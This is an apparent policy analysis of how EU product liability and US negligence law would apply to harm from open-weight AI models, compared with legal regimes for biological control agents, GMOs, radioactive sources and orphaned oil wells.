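The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether customers download it or use it through a cloud service. The directive's recitals exclude mere information, such as e-books and source code. A developer could argue that a file of weights is also mere information, but the argument seems weak because weights do harm when a computer runs them rather than when somebody reads them.

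GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo all came out before the changeover. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software. Someone hurt by a misused copy of K3.1 Pro in 2028 might therefore have to rely on the 1985 rules. Manufacturers place physical goods on the market one item at a time, so the victim could argue that each later download is a new product. But the Commission's AI Act guidelines treat the first upload as the moment a model is placed on the market, which supports the developer.

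Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack gets no compensation, though an injured patient might. Financial loss or a breach of privacy alone does not qualify.

The directive excludes free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A student who posts a derivative on Hugging Face would normally be exempt. If a company then builds that derivative into a product, the company, not the student, is liable for its defects.

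A company's own free release is harder to classify. Supply is commercial if the company charges a price, and usually if it asks for personal data in return, but free products can be commercial too. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks the business context matters more than the price for a free tool on a company's website, but is not certain. By that reasoning, the directive would cover most releases by large developers, because they publish weights to win customers. Some of these releases may not count as open source. The recitals describe open-source software as free for anyone to run, change and redistribute, whereas GLM-5.3's licence requires the largest hosts to pass a review first.

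Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but such terms have no effect against an injured person under the directive.

Member states must pass their own laws to apply the directive by 9 December, and several will probably be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, its first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

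### What counts as the manufacturer's control?

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something still within its control, such as an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification.

A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to a modification. A host clearly qualifies, but a developer of published weights is a borderline case. Moonshot can publish a corrected version of K3.1 Pro, which seems to count as being able to supply updates, but it can't make anyone install it. Under the recitals, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update when installing it is beyond its control. A developer might therefore be liable if a hospital never received a fix it would have installed, but not for failing to update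 a criminal's copy.

Control also affects liability for dangers that nobody knew about. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. A manufacturer still in control has to keep up with new knowledge, whereas one that has given up control can rely on what was discoverable at release. Publishing the weights could therefore leave a developer with less liability than hosting the model. But the developer cannot use this defence if it skipped a test that would have found the danger. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

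Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer too. But an open licence expressly permits modification, so a modifier could argue that the developer consented and kept control. If that argument succeeded, developers would be responsible for derivatives they have never heard of. A court could avoid this result by requiring consent to the particular change. The recitals give this reading some support, since under them a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to prohibit it.

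The definition of a substantial modification is also awkward. Where product safety rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must change or increase the danger. This could cover a change that uses far less compute than the AI Act's threshold for modifiers. But if the definition is read literally, a developer that tests its model with the safeguards removed has foreseen their removal, so the person who removes them might not count as a manufacturer. The directive partly avoids this problem by also treating anyone who puts their own name on a product as its manufacturer.

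### Negligence in the United States

An American victim would probably rely on negligence, a state-law claim that requires the defendant to have been careless. According to Lawfare, the victim has to show that each element is more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury was closely enough connected to the breach for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

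Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the best basis for suing developers of general-purpose models. An abstract of the article in The ALI Adviser argues that only negligence is broad enough to cover the many ways models can cause harm, including open-source release and poor security for weights. American product liability is a less certain route, partly because it focuses on commercial products and their consumers.

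According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), developers may owe a duty of care to third parties as well as to customers. Victims are most likely to establish this duty when they are physically injured, because American courts are much more reluctant to compensate third parties for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

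*Breach.* Under a well-known formula, conduct is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of avoiding it. Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1%. This would reduce expected harm by $5 million, so skipping the tests would be negligent if the total cost of the delay to everyone was less than $5 million. Courts rarely have such precise numbers. Following common practice would help a developer's defence but would not be conclusive, especially since Paskov and colleagues found that common practice in testing open-weight models is weak.

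Negligence law limits liability to foreseeable harm because it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not have expected. Abungu (2026) explains that this limit is hard to apply to AI, which can cause harm in ways that no human explicitly foresaw. Deliberate misuse of open weights is usually easier to foresee. Z.AI warned about GLM-5.3's hacking skills before publishing the model, so it would struggle to argue that a hacking attack using the model was unforeseeable.

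*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that a developer might argue that a user who defeats its safeguards breaks the chain of causation. Most American courts would ask whether the crime was reasonably foreseeable, though states may differ. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. This rule seems right for open weights, since it would be strange to excuse a developer because criminals removed the safeguards if publishing was careless precisely because they would probably do so.

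Courts have started to hear claims over general-purpose models, but the suits against Character.AI and OpenAI that Ramakrishnan cites concern hosted chatbots. Those companies ran the service and could keep records of the conversations, so the suits leave open how a court would treat a developer that did not run the service and had no such records.

Some state lawmakers want stricter rules. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would make developers pay for injuries to people who were not using the model if a person who did what the model did would have been negligent or acted intentionally. The victim would not need to show that the developer had been careless.

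### One attack under both systems

Suppose that in February 2027 a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking. An anonymous person removes its safeguards and posts the modified model for free. A second company runs the modified model as a paid service under its own brand, without testing it or checking its customers. One customer uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a permanent injury because treatment is delayed.

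| Possible defendant | EU directive | US negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liable if the model was defective at release, or if the developer kept control over the modification | Liable if publishing was careless, the misuse was foreseeable and the release made a difference |
| Anonymous modifier | Probably exempt, having acted outside any business | Possibly liable, if anyone can find them |
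| Company running the derivative | Liable as a manufacturer if the derivative is defective, because it uses its own brand | Probably the easiest to sue, because it could have tested the model and stopped the customer |

The patient can also sue the customer for deliberate wrongdoing in either place (in the EU, under national law), but may never learn who the customer was.

The hardest step under the directive is showing a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a model that does what a criminal asks may not seem defective in the ordinary sense. The patient would do better to show that the developer or the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, because the court would then presume a defect. For example, if the developer had skipped the risk assessment that the AI Act requires, the patient could argue that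 this was such a breach. If the product is defective, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The recitals illustrate this last point with an attacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. That example fits the hospital software the attacker broke into better than it fits the AI model, so the patient's easiest claim might be against the software's maker.

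In the United States, the developer's best defence would probably be that its release added little marginal risk. If the attacker could have done the same with GLM-5.3, the patient would have been injured even without the new release. Each additional open model with similar skills makes this defence easier to use. The company running the derivative could make the same argument, but it would look worse coming from a business that could have noticed the attack and took no precautions.

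The directive does not cover the hospital's own financial losses, so in Europe the hospital would have to rely on contracts or national fault-based law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

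### Proving which model did it

The patient's case is easier to prove in this scenario because a company ran the derivative and probably kept records. If the attacker had used a private copy, investigators might not be able to identify the model. Suppose the evidence leaves a 45% chance that the attacker used model A, 35% for model B and 20% for model C. None of these exceeds the 50% threshold that American negligence law normally sets, so the patient loses against all three developers even though one of their models was certainly involved.

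In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court considered a drug that many companies had made to the same formula. It let a victim who could not identify which company had made the drug that harmed her recover damages from several of them in proportion to their market shares. This rule would be difficult to apply to AI models because they are not interchangeable and download counts are a poor measure of use.

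European claimants get more help with technical evidence. If a case is excessively difficult to prove because of its complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or connection unless the defendant proves otherwise. A court can also order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the defendant refuses. But these rules don't establish which model the attacker used if it was a private copy.

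Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product enters the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Some copies of a model may last longer.

### Defendants who cannot pay or are out of reach

A developer that loses in court can pay only what it has. Suppose a company worth $2 billion is about to publish a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, but the company's expected loss is at most $2 million because it can lose only the $2 billion it has. A $10 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore be well worth it for society but not for the company. The problem is worse with individuals or small firms that modify a model, since they may have almost no assets.

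The directive does not allow member states to cap a manufacturer's liability, but this cannot make an insolvent company pay. It allows but does not require member states to use compensation schemes when nobody liable can pay. Regulators of some physical hazards deal with the risk of insolvency by requiring money in advance, through bonds or clean-up funds.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes its importer and its authorised representative liable. If there is neither, the claimant can turn to a fulfilment provider, a company that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. These rules work well for physical goods, but a model uploaded from China may have no importer, and a repository does not obviously fit a definition based on handling parcels. The AI Act may help, since it requires a foreign developer of a systemic-risk model to appoint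 a representative in the EU, whom an injured person might be able to sue.

An American court would first need jurisdiction over the foreign developer, and the victim would then have to collect any damages. Collecting is easier if the developer also sells a hosted service in the United States, because it has customers and income there to lose.

### Would liability stop useful releases?

The main argument against liability is that a developer that gives its weights away receives only a small part of the benefit but could have to pay for all the harm. Suppose a release is worth $5 million to the developer and $100 million to everyone else, with an expected harm of $20 million. Society gains $85 million overall. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $15 million, so it would keep the weights private.

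*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from claims over users' misuse. The protection could be complete, or it could be a presumption in the developer's favour that a victim could overturn. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model. For open-weight models, complete protection would remove the developer's liability for the main danger, which is misuse by other people.

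Choi (2026) replies in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that special treatment for open-source developers relies on the discredited idea that charities should be immune from liability. Someone who gives away a useful thing still has to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives more weight to public benefits than strict liability does. In the example above, a careful developer would not be liable under negligence and could still publish. Choi's reply is convincing for a company that can afford to test its model, but less so for a small laboratory, which legal costs could ruin even if it won in court. The EU's exclusion for non-commercial software helps some small developers.

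Ramakrishnan raises the more serious objection that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers and disclosing what they find. A test that reveals a danger can become evidence against the company that ran it. Because society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after harm occurs are not enough, and that a government body or credible independent experts should check developers' work in advance.

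## How does the law treat living organisms that cannot be recalled once released?

Governments were releasing organisms they could not recall long before AI developers began publishing model weights. In classical biological control, they import a natural enemy of a foreign pest, such as an insect that eats an invasive weed, and release it to breed. If it establishes itself, it spreads without further help and may suppress the pest for decades at very little cost. O'Brien and Thomas (1998), in *Rabbit calicivirus*, point out that the same qualities cause the drawbacks, because nobody can manage a self-replicating organism or undo its release.

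This makes biological control a closer parallel to open weights than a chemical plant is. The rules on biological control focus on the decision to release and leave most of the work afterwards to the government.

### From application to release

The main international standard is ISPM 3, the International Plant Protection Convention's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2017). The convention has more than 180 members, each with a national plant protection authority. The standard calls the released organism an "agent".

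| Stage | What happens | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Identify the pest and the agent, list the agent's known hosts, and describe possible hazards to other species | Importer |
| Risk analysis | Assess whether the agent could become a pest itself, and what else it might do to the environment | Authority |
| Quarantine | Where appropriate, breed the agent in a secure station, preferably for at least one generation, to confirm its identity and get rid of parasites and diseases | Authority, with the station's researchers |
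| Approval | Authorise the release, sometimes only in certain areas, and preferably tell neighbouring countries first | Authority |
| Follow-up | Keep records for tracing the agent, plan for unexpected harm, and act if it happens | Authority |

The importer has almost nothing left to do after the release, since it has no more control over a beetle in the wild than anyone else. With no operator in control, it is sensible to give the follow-up to a public authority. But this arrangement is weak because the authority "may" monitor the agent's effects but does not have to.

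Most of the scientific work goes into host-specificity testing to find out what else the agent will eat. *Successes We May Not Have Had* (Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2014) explains the usual method. In a no-choice test, researchers give an insect one plant species at a time and see whether it can complete its life cycle. The plants on which it can do so make up its fundamental host range, which may be much larger than its realized host range, the plants it uses in the wild. Researchers test the weed's closest relatives first because a specialised insect is most likely to accept plants similar to its usual food.

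The difference between the plants an insect can develop on in the laboratory and those it attacks in the wild can decide an application to release it. South Africa approved three beetles for use against invasive nightshades even though they could develop on eggplant in the laboratory. Nobody had recorded them as eggplant pests in their native range. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, report that one of the beetles is now abundant and heavily damages its target weed, with a single known attack on a private eggplant patch.

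National law adds a political decision. Under Australia's Biological Control Act 1984, as O'Brien and Thomas described it in the 1990s, the agriculture ministers of Australia's federal, state and territory governments and of New Zealand all had to agree to start the process. The public could then comment. Before approving an agent, the responsible minister had to be satisfied that it could control the pest and that releasing it would do less harm than leaving the pest alone or controlling it another way. This comparison resembles the marginal-risk test for AI models, except that it also counts the harm from doing nothing.

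### How often do the tests get it wrong?

Some early releases involved almost no testing. Australians once released cats to control rabbits, which may have added to the country's feral cat problem. The best-known failure is the cane toad, which scientists released in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane. The toad did little to control the beetles, and its poison kills native predators that try to eat it. Even a crude test of its diet should have ruled it out, because cane toads eat almost anything they can swallow.

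Biological weed control has a much better record. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 agents and rated their known effects on other plants on a five-step scale from minimal to massive, adapted from one that New Zealand's regulator uses. Of these agents, 91.6% had no recorded effect and another 7.6% had caused minimal or minor damage. Four agents, or 0.8%, had reduced whole populations of other plants.

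Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer counted every recorded attack on a native or useful plant, however brief. By that stricter measure, 60 of the 457 agents released up to 2008 (13.1%) had attacked such a plant. The rate fell from 18.2% of agents first released by 1960 to 9.9% of those first released between 1991 and 2008. The share that could live indefinitely on another plant fell from 12% to 1%. Better tests, stricter regulators or both could explain the improvement.

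The review also divided the attacks into 132 separate cases. Researchers had predicted 70 of them, or could have done so from what they knew at the time. In 58 of the remaining 62, nobody had tested the plant that was attacked. The other four involved plants that researchers had tested and thought safe, and none of those attacks did significant harm. Host-specificity tests are therefore reliable for the plants they include.

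One of the four cases was the broom seed beetle. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* records that researchers expected it to attack no plants other than broom in New Zealand, but it did. They had tested it only in trials where it could choose between plants. In the field, a seed-eating insect may be active when its preferred plant has no seeds and only other plants are available.

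The worst outcomes came when people ignored available evidence. In the 1960s, researchers studied the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* as a way to control invasive thistles in North America. Surveys in Europe had already found it on several groups of thistles, but regulators cared mainly about crops and did not require tests on native plants. Researchers tested only one native thistle from the main group at risk. The weevil now eats the seeds of native thistles, including Pitcher's thistle, which is listed as threatened in the United States and Canada. Suckling and Sforza think no regulator would permit the release today.

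The cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* caused harm in a country that had not approved its release. In 1957, authorities released it on Caribbean islands to control native cacti they regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, by itself or on nursery plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus there. The release was legal where it happened, much as Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3 was.

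These figures probably understate the damage because few people look for it. New Zealand may have the most thorough surveys in the world. Eight of the 50 agents released there (16%) are known to attack plants other than their targets, but researchers have systematically surveyed only 33, and eight of 33 is 24%. Both reviews argue that somebody would have noticed a major decline in a plant population, which is plausible in the countries that use biological control most. *Successes We May Not Have Had* recommends making formal monitoring a condition of the American release permit.

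The benefits are uncertain too. O'Brien and Thomas cite a survey in which 76% of weed control agents failed completely and only 6% were spectacular successes. *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?*, a review of more than 425 papers led by the Chicago Botanic Garden, found that most of the studies were not properly designed to measure an agent's effect on the growth of weed populations. A small chance of permanent harm is harder to justify if the agent probably won't work.

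### The rabbit virus that escaped before approval

A permit system also has to keep the organism contained until someone decides whether to release it. Australia failed to do this with rabbit calicivirus, which kills most adult rabbits it infects.

In 1991 scientists imported the virus into a high-security laboratory. They inoculated 33 other species, from koalas and kiwis to cattle, and found no sign of infection. In March 1995 they began field trials on Wardang Island, about four kilometres off the coast of South Australia. They kept the rabbits in fenced pens, checked the fences every day, and used traps and sprays against insects.

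Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) links the virus's escape to an experiment that began on 13 September. Warm weather a few days later increased insect activity, which probably helped the virus reach other rabbits inside the quarantine area. It had reached the mainland by October. In *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (2004), Story, Berman and colleagues found that the virus had reached Queensland by December and crossed the state at 91 kilometres a month or more. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the official release had been due in 1998.

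The government continued with the approval process anyway. It considered 472 public submissions, of which 78% supported release and 9% opposed it. Ministers unanimously approved the virus in September 1996. The approval allowed more than 700 official releases, but refusing it would not have removed the virus from the wild.

New Zealand's government decided in July 1997 not to introduce the rabbit virus, but it appeared there in August anyway. Besides insects, people may also have spread the virus in the region. Animal People's *War on rabbits goes awry Down Under* (1996) reported that Australian farmers were paying $75 for each infected rabbit to spread the disease on their own land. A regulator trying to contain something useful has to allow for people who want it. Meta faced the same problem when somebody leaked its LLaMA weights.

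The escape did less damage than it could have because the scientists had tested for danger to other species before taking the virus out of the laboratory. The island trials mainly tested how well the virus worked on wild rabbits. AI developers could follow the same order and finish the most important safety tests before they share weights with anyone outside. They also need to keep the tests secure, because worst-case testing can produce a more dangerous version of the model than the one they intend to publish.

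### The EU's consent for genetically modified organisms

The European Union has a more detailed system for genetically modified organisms (GMOs), such as crops with added genes. Its *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), since amended, starts from the premise that released organisms may reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects. It requires developers to proceed "step by step", reducing containment and increasing the scale of release only if the previous step gave good results.

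A developer needs written consent before a field trial and again before putting the organism on the market, even if it will be given away. For a trial, the developer submits a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan, and the national authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for further information. For marketing, the authority prepares an assessment that other EU countries and the Commission can challenge. The consent lasts at most ten years and specifies how the organism may be used, what monitoring the developer must do and for how long. To renew it, the developer must report the monitoring results.

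The developer's duties continue after the organism is on sale. If users or anyone else provide new information about a risk, the developer must immediately take the measures necessary to protect people and the environment, and inform the authority. The authority can propose changing or ending the consent, and a country with good evidence of a risk can provisionally ban the organism's use or sale on its territory. Countries also keep registers of where GMOs are grown.

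Ending a consent stops lawful sales but does not remove an organism that has spread. The directive's recitals acknowledge this problem, stating that "means should be sought" for retrieving GMOs in the event of severe risk. A farmer can destroy a field of maize, but not the pollen or seed that has already blown away.

Much of this could apply to open weights. If Moonshot had needed a similar consent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have had to submit a monitoring plan before publishing the model and report any new danger at once. The register of locations would not work, since nobody knows where all the copies are. The ordinary procedure for changing a consent would also be too slow. Under the directive's original time limits, the authority has 60 days to send its assessment to the Commission, the Commission has 30 days to circulate it, and the countries then have 75 days to settle any disagreement.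 The total of up to 165 days is longer than K3.1 Pro took to overtake Kimi K3, so an AI version would have to rely more on emergency powers.

A fixed expiry date is useful because it forces someone to review the evidence again. However, Applied Microbiology International describes a proposal to remove the time limit for genetically modified micro-organisms, which would end the renewal reviews.

### Lighter rules for small changes

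The EU has also exempted some modified plants from the full procedure. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, which covers plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Category 2 plants have larger or more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

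The regulation deals with small changes that can have large effects, a problem that also arises with modified AI models. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot be in Category 1, however few changes they have. The Commission could similarly make an exception to its compute threshold for anyone who deliberately removes an AI model's safeguards.

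### Who is the operator of an organism in the wild?

The United Nations' *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2010) is an international treaty on who should respond when modified organisms that have crossed a border cause significant damage to biodiversity. It also takes risks to human health into account, but it does not cover ordinary biological control agents such as the thistle weevil.

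Like Seveso III, the protocol gives duties to an "operator", but it defines the term much more broadly. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 2. Use of terms* counts "any person in direct or indirect control" of the organism as an operator. Depending on national law, the operator could be the permit holder, the developer, the producer, the person who put the organism on the market, or an exporter, importer, carrier or supplier.

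The definition still depends on control, so a developer could argue that it stopped being the operator when the organism spread. But nobody controls an organism that breeds in the wild, so under that reading the protocol would rarely apply in the cases where it matters most. The list makes more sense if it refers to people who once had control and made decisions that led to the damage. National law can settle the question by expressly naming the developer or permit holder as the operator.

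When damage occurs, the operator must inform the authority immediately, evaluate the damage and take reasonable measures to contain, reduce or repair it. The operator must also act beforehand if damage is sufficiently likely. The authority identifies the operator responsible, and can take the measures itself and recover the cost. These duties do not require the operator to retrieve every organism.

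A similar definition for AI could include Moonshot as the developer, Hugging Face as a supplier and any company that runs the model for customers. After an attack using K3.1 Pro, a government could require Moonshot to help identify the weakness and warn other likely targets, or to pay for someone else to do it. Moonshot could do either task without controlling the attacker's copy. The law would have to specify who does what, because each company on a long list of possible operators has a reason to wait for the others to act.

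The protocol has serious limits. The authority has to show that a particular organism caused the damage, and it would be just as hard to show that a private copy of a model did. Countries may cap the costs they recover and choose whether to require financial security. The protocol took effect in March 2018, according to WIPO's *Nagoya* (2010). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to Nagoya* listed 55 members in March 2026, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and India, but not the United States or China, where the leading open-weight models come from.

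### Why a beetle is easier to test than a model

A no-choice test is the nearest thing in biology to a worst-case test of an AI model, because it is meant to show what the organism can do rather than what it normally does. Biologists can sometimes discount a bad result, as they did with the South African beetles, since wild beetles are rarely confined with nothing but eggplant. AI developers have much less reason to discount one, because an attacker can recreate the test conditions and then retrain the model to go beyond them.

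Organisms can evolve after release. The myxoma virus, which Australia introduced in 1951 to kill rabbits, changed measurably in virulence within two years. But nobody deliberately redesigns a released organism, whereas some people modify open-weight models to defeat safety tests. Even an accidental difference can make a prediction wrong. In one of the four cases where a tested plant came under attack, researchers had tested a different population of the moth from the one released. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer recommend releasing only the tested population. A developer can follow that advice for the original weights but not for anyone else's derivatives.

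Biologists also have a better idea of what to test than AI testers do. About three-quarters of the recorded attacks were on plants in the same family as the target weed, so researchers can use a family tree to choose which plants to test. AI testers can guess that a model good at programming will be good at hacking, but they have no comparable guide to everything people might do with it. For example, GLM-5.3's browser attacks became known only after its release.

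It would therefore be a mistake to expect AI models that had passed a similar approval process to match the safety record of biological control. Even matching that record might not be enough. Of the agents released to control weeds, 0.8% damaged populations of other plants. If each release of model weights independently had the same chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of 100 releases would do so would be about 55%. That risk may be tolerable when the potential harm is damage to a thistle population, but not when it is an epidemic.

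Model weights are easier to control than living organisms in one respect, because they do not spread on their own. Somebody has to copy and run them, and for a large model that usually involves a repository or an inference provider that can stop supplying it. No company could cut off the supply of cactus moths when they became established in Florida.

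## How does the law treat physical hazards whose operator has gone?

People who release insects to control weeds never expect to control the insects afterward, whereas the owner of an oil well or a radiotherapy machine expects to stay in control of it. But that owner may go bankrupt, move away or neglect it. The law then has to determine who else must make the hazard safe and who must pay for the work.

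### An abandoned radiotherapy machine in Goiânia

*The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the International Atomic Energy Agency's account of an accident in Brazil, describes how a hazard lost its operator without the authorities noticing. Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy institute in Goiânia moved to new premises. It took one treatment machine and left another, which contained radioactive caesium-137, in the old building, where ownership of the contents was in dispute. The institute's licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible for telling the national nuclear commission about any significant change, but the commission did not receive the required notice. Demolition of the site left the treatment rooms standing but derelict.

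On 13 September 1987, two people who thought the machine might have scrap value removed the part that held the caesium. They took it home and, while trying to dismantle it, broke open the capsule. A junkyard owner bought the remains and noticed the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look, and several families received fragments the size of rice grains. Within days people were falling ill. One of them suspected the capsule and took what was left of it to the city's public health department.

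Four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. They demolished seven homes and stored about 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

The commission knew who was responsible for the machine because it had approved the import of the caesium in 1971, but it had no way of noticing that they had stopped looking after the machine.

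The clean-up was possible because instruments can detect radiation from a distance. A helicopter crew surveyed more than 67 square kilometres of the city in two days and found only one minor contaminated area that teams on foot had missed. The IAEA estimates that the contamination found contained about 44 of the source's 50.9 terabecquerels of radioactivity, or 86%. Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so even the part that nobody found becomes less dangerous. An aerial survey could not detect copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the copies do not decay over time.

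### Registration and advance payment for radioactive sources

The European Union adopted special rules for high-activity radioactive sources in 2003. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive* (2003) cited a rough estimate that suppliers had delivered 500,000 sealed sources to the 15 member states over 50 years, of which about 110,000 were still in use. The sources most likely to go missing were about 30,000 that holders no longer used but still kept on their premises. Disposal costs the last holder money and brings in none, so holders are tempted to put it off.

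The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2003/122/Euratom* (2003) therefore requires a hospital or company to get authorisation before it acquires a radioactive source. The authority can grant this only if there is a plan for the source's eventual disposal and financial security to pay for it, even if the holder goes out of business. The manufacturer must give each source a unique number. The holder must regularly check that the source is still in place, send the authority its records at least once a year, and report every transfer. The Commission wanted authorities to treat missing annual records as a sign that sources were at risk. In Goiânia, that could have prompted a visit months before the accident.

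Some radioactive sources escape control anyway and are known as orphan sources. Each member state must be ready to recover them and have a system for paying the costs. It must also encourage the use of detectors at places such as large scrapyards and customs posts. *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) has since replaced the 2003 law but keeps its main provisions.

The European Commission's *Control of high-activity sealed radioactive sources in Europe* (2015) counted about 30,700 high-activity sources and found that member states generally complied well, except that 14 of the 27 countries had difficulty organising searches for old orphan sources. Some governments argued that they had not yet discovered any orphan sources, but this is weak evidence if nobody has searched for them. In the United Kingdom, a government-funded programme collected more than 11,000 unwanted sources, mostly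 from public bodies, for £7.14 million, or about £650 each.

It is harder to tell how well the financial security works. HERCA, an association of European radiation protection authorities, surveyed 22 countries and found that 17 had some form of it. Typical amounts ranged from about €1,000 to €14 million. Portugal requires 10% of the purchase price, which may have little to do with the cost of disposal. Regulators reported few cases, if any, in which they had used the money. This may be because the requirement makes holders more careful, or because few of them have gone bankrupt.

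Radioactive sources continue to go missing. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that 34 countries told the IAEA of 236 incidents in 2025, and that contaminated goods still turn up at metal recycling sites.

### Oil wells and bonds that are too small

An oil well stops earning money just when its operator has to pay to plug it and restore the land. On US federal land, the operator must therefore provide a bond, either money or a guarantee, before disturbing the ground. If the operator fails to do the work, the Bureau of Land Management can use the bond to pay for it.

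For decades, the minimum bond was $10,000 for all of an operator's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all its wells in a state and $150,000 for all its wells in the country. *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the government had not adjusted these minimums for inflation since the 1950s and 1960s, and that most bonds were no higher than the minimum. Of the bonds it could link to wells, the GAO judged 84% too low to pay for restoring all the wells they covered.

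Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*, by a campaign group, puts the average cost of restoring a well site at $71,000. The bonds covered very little of that:

| Bonds on federal land | Average bond per well | Share of the $71,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| All bonds, 2018 | $2,122 | 3% |
| All bonds, 2023 | $3,873 | 5% |
| Nationwide bonds, as reported in 2024 | $671 | 1% |

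According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells. Restoring them all would cost about $21 million, but the bond would pay less than $200,000. An operator with few other assets could save a great deal by walking away.

In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bonds to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state, and abolished nationwide bonds. It has since postponed the deadline for the larger state bonds to June 2027, in *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*. Its *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), published in June, proposed a return to the old minimums. The Bureau argues that large bonds tie up capital that companies could use for production, and that it can still raise any bond that a review finds too low.

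Western Organization of Resource Councils' *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision Could Devastate Parts of the Rural West* opposes the change but quotes the Bureau's estimate that operators would save $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year, while the Bureau and the public would lose $1.3 million to $3 million, plus other losses it did not estimate in dollars. The change could be worthwhile on those figures. But the Bureau could also raise individual bonds under the old rules, and most stayed at the minimum. It has since tightened its reviews, so the reviews may work better this time.

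Offshore bonding requirements may loosen too. Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* notes that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico's federal waters were overdue for decommissioning in 2024.

Operators have left a very large number of oil and gas wells for the public to plug. High Country News' *Trump halts historic orphaned well-plugging program* gives the Interior Department's estimate of about 157,000 documented orphaned wells. USGS's *Analysis of the United States Documented Unplugged Orphaned Oil and Gas Well* cites an estimate of 310,000 to 800,000 more that are missing from the records. IOGCC, the association of oil-producing states, compiled the estimate of missing wells. That range may be too narrow, because six states gave no figure for IOGCC's 2024 update and seven reported none.

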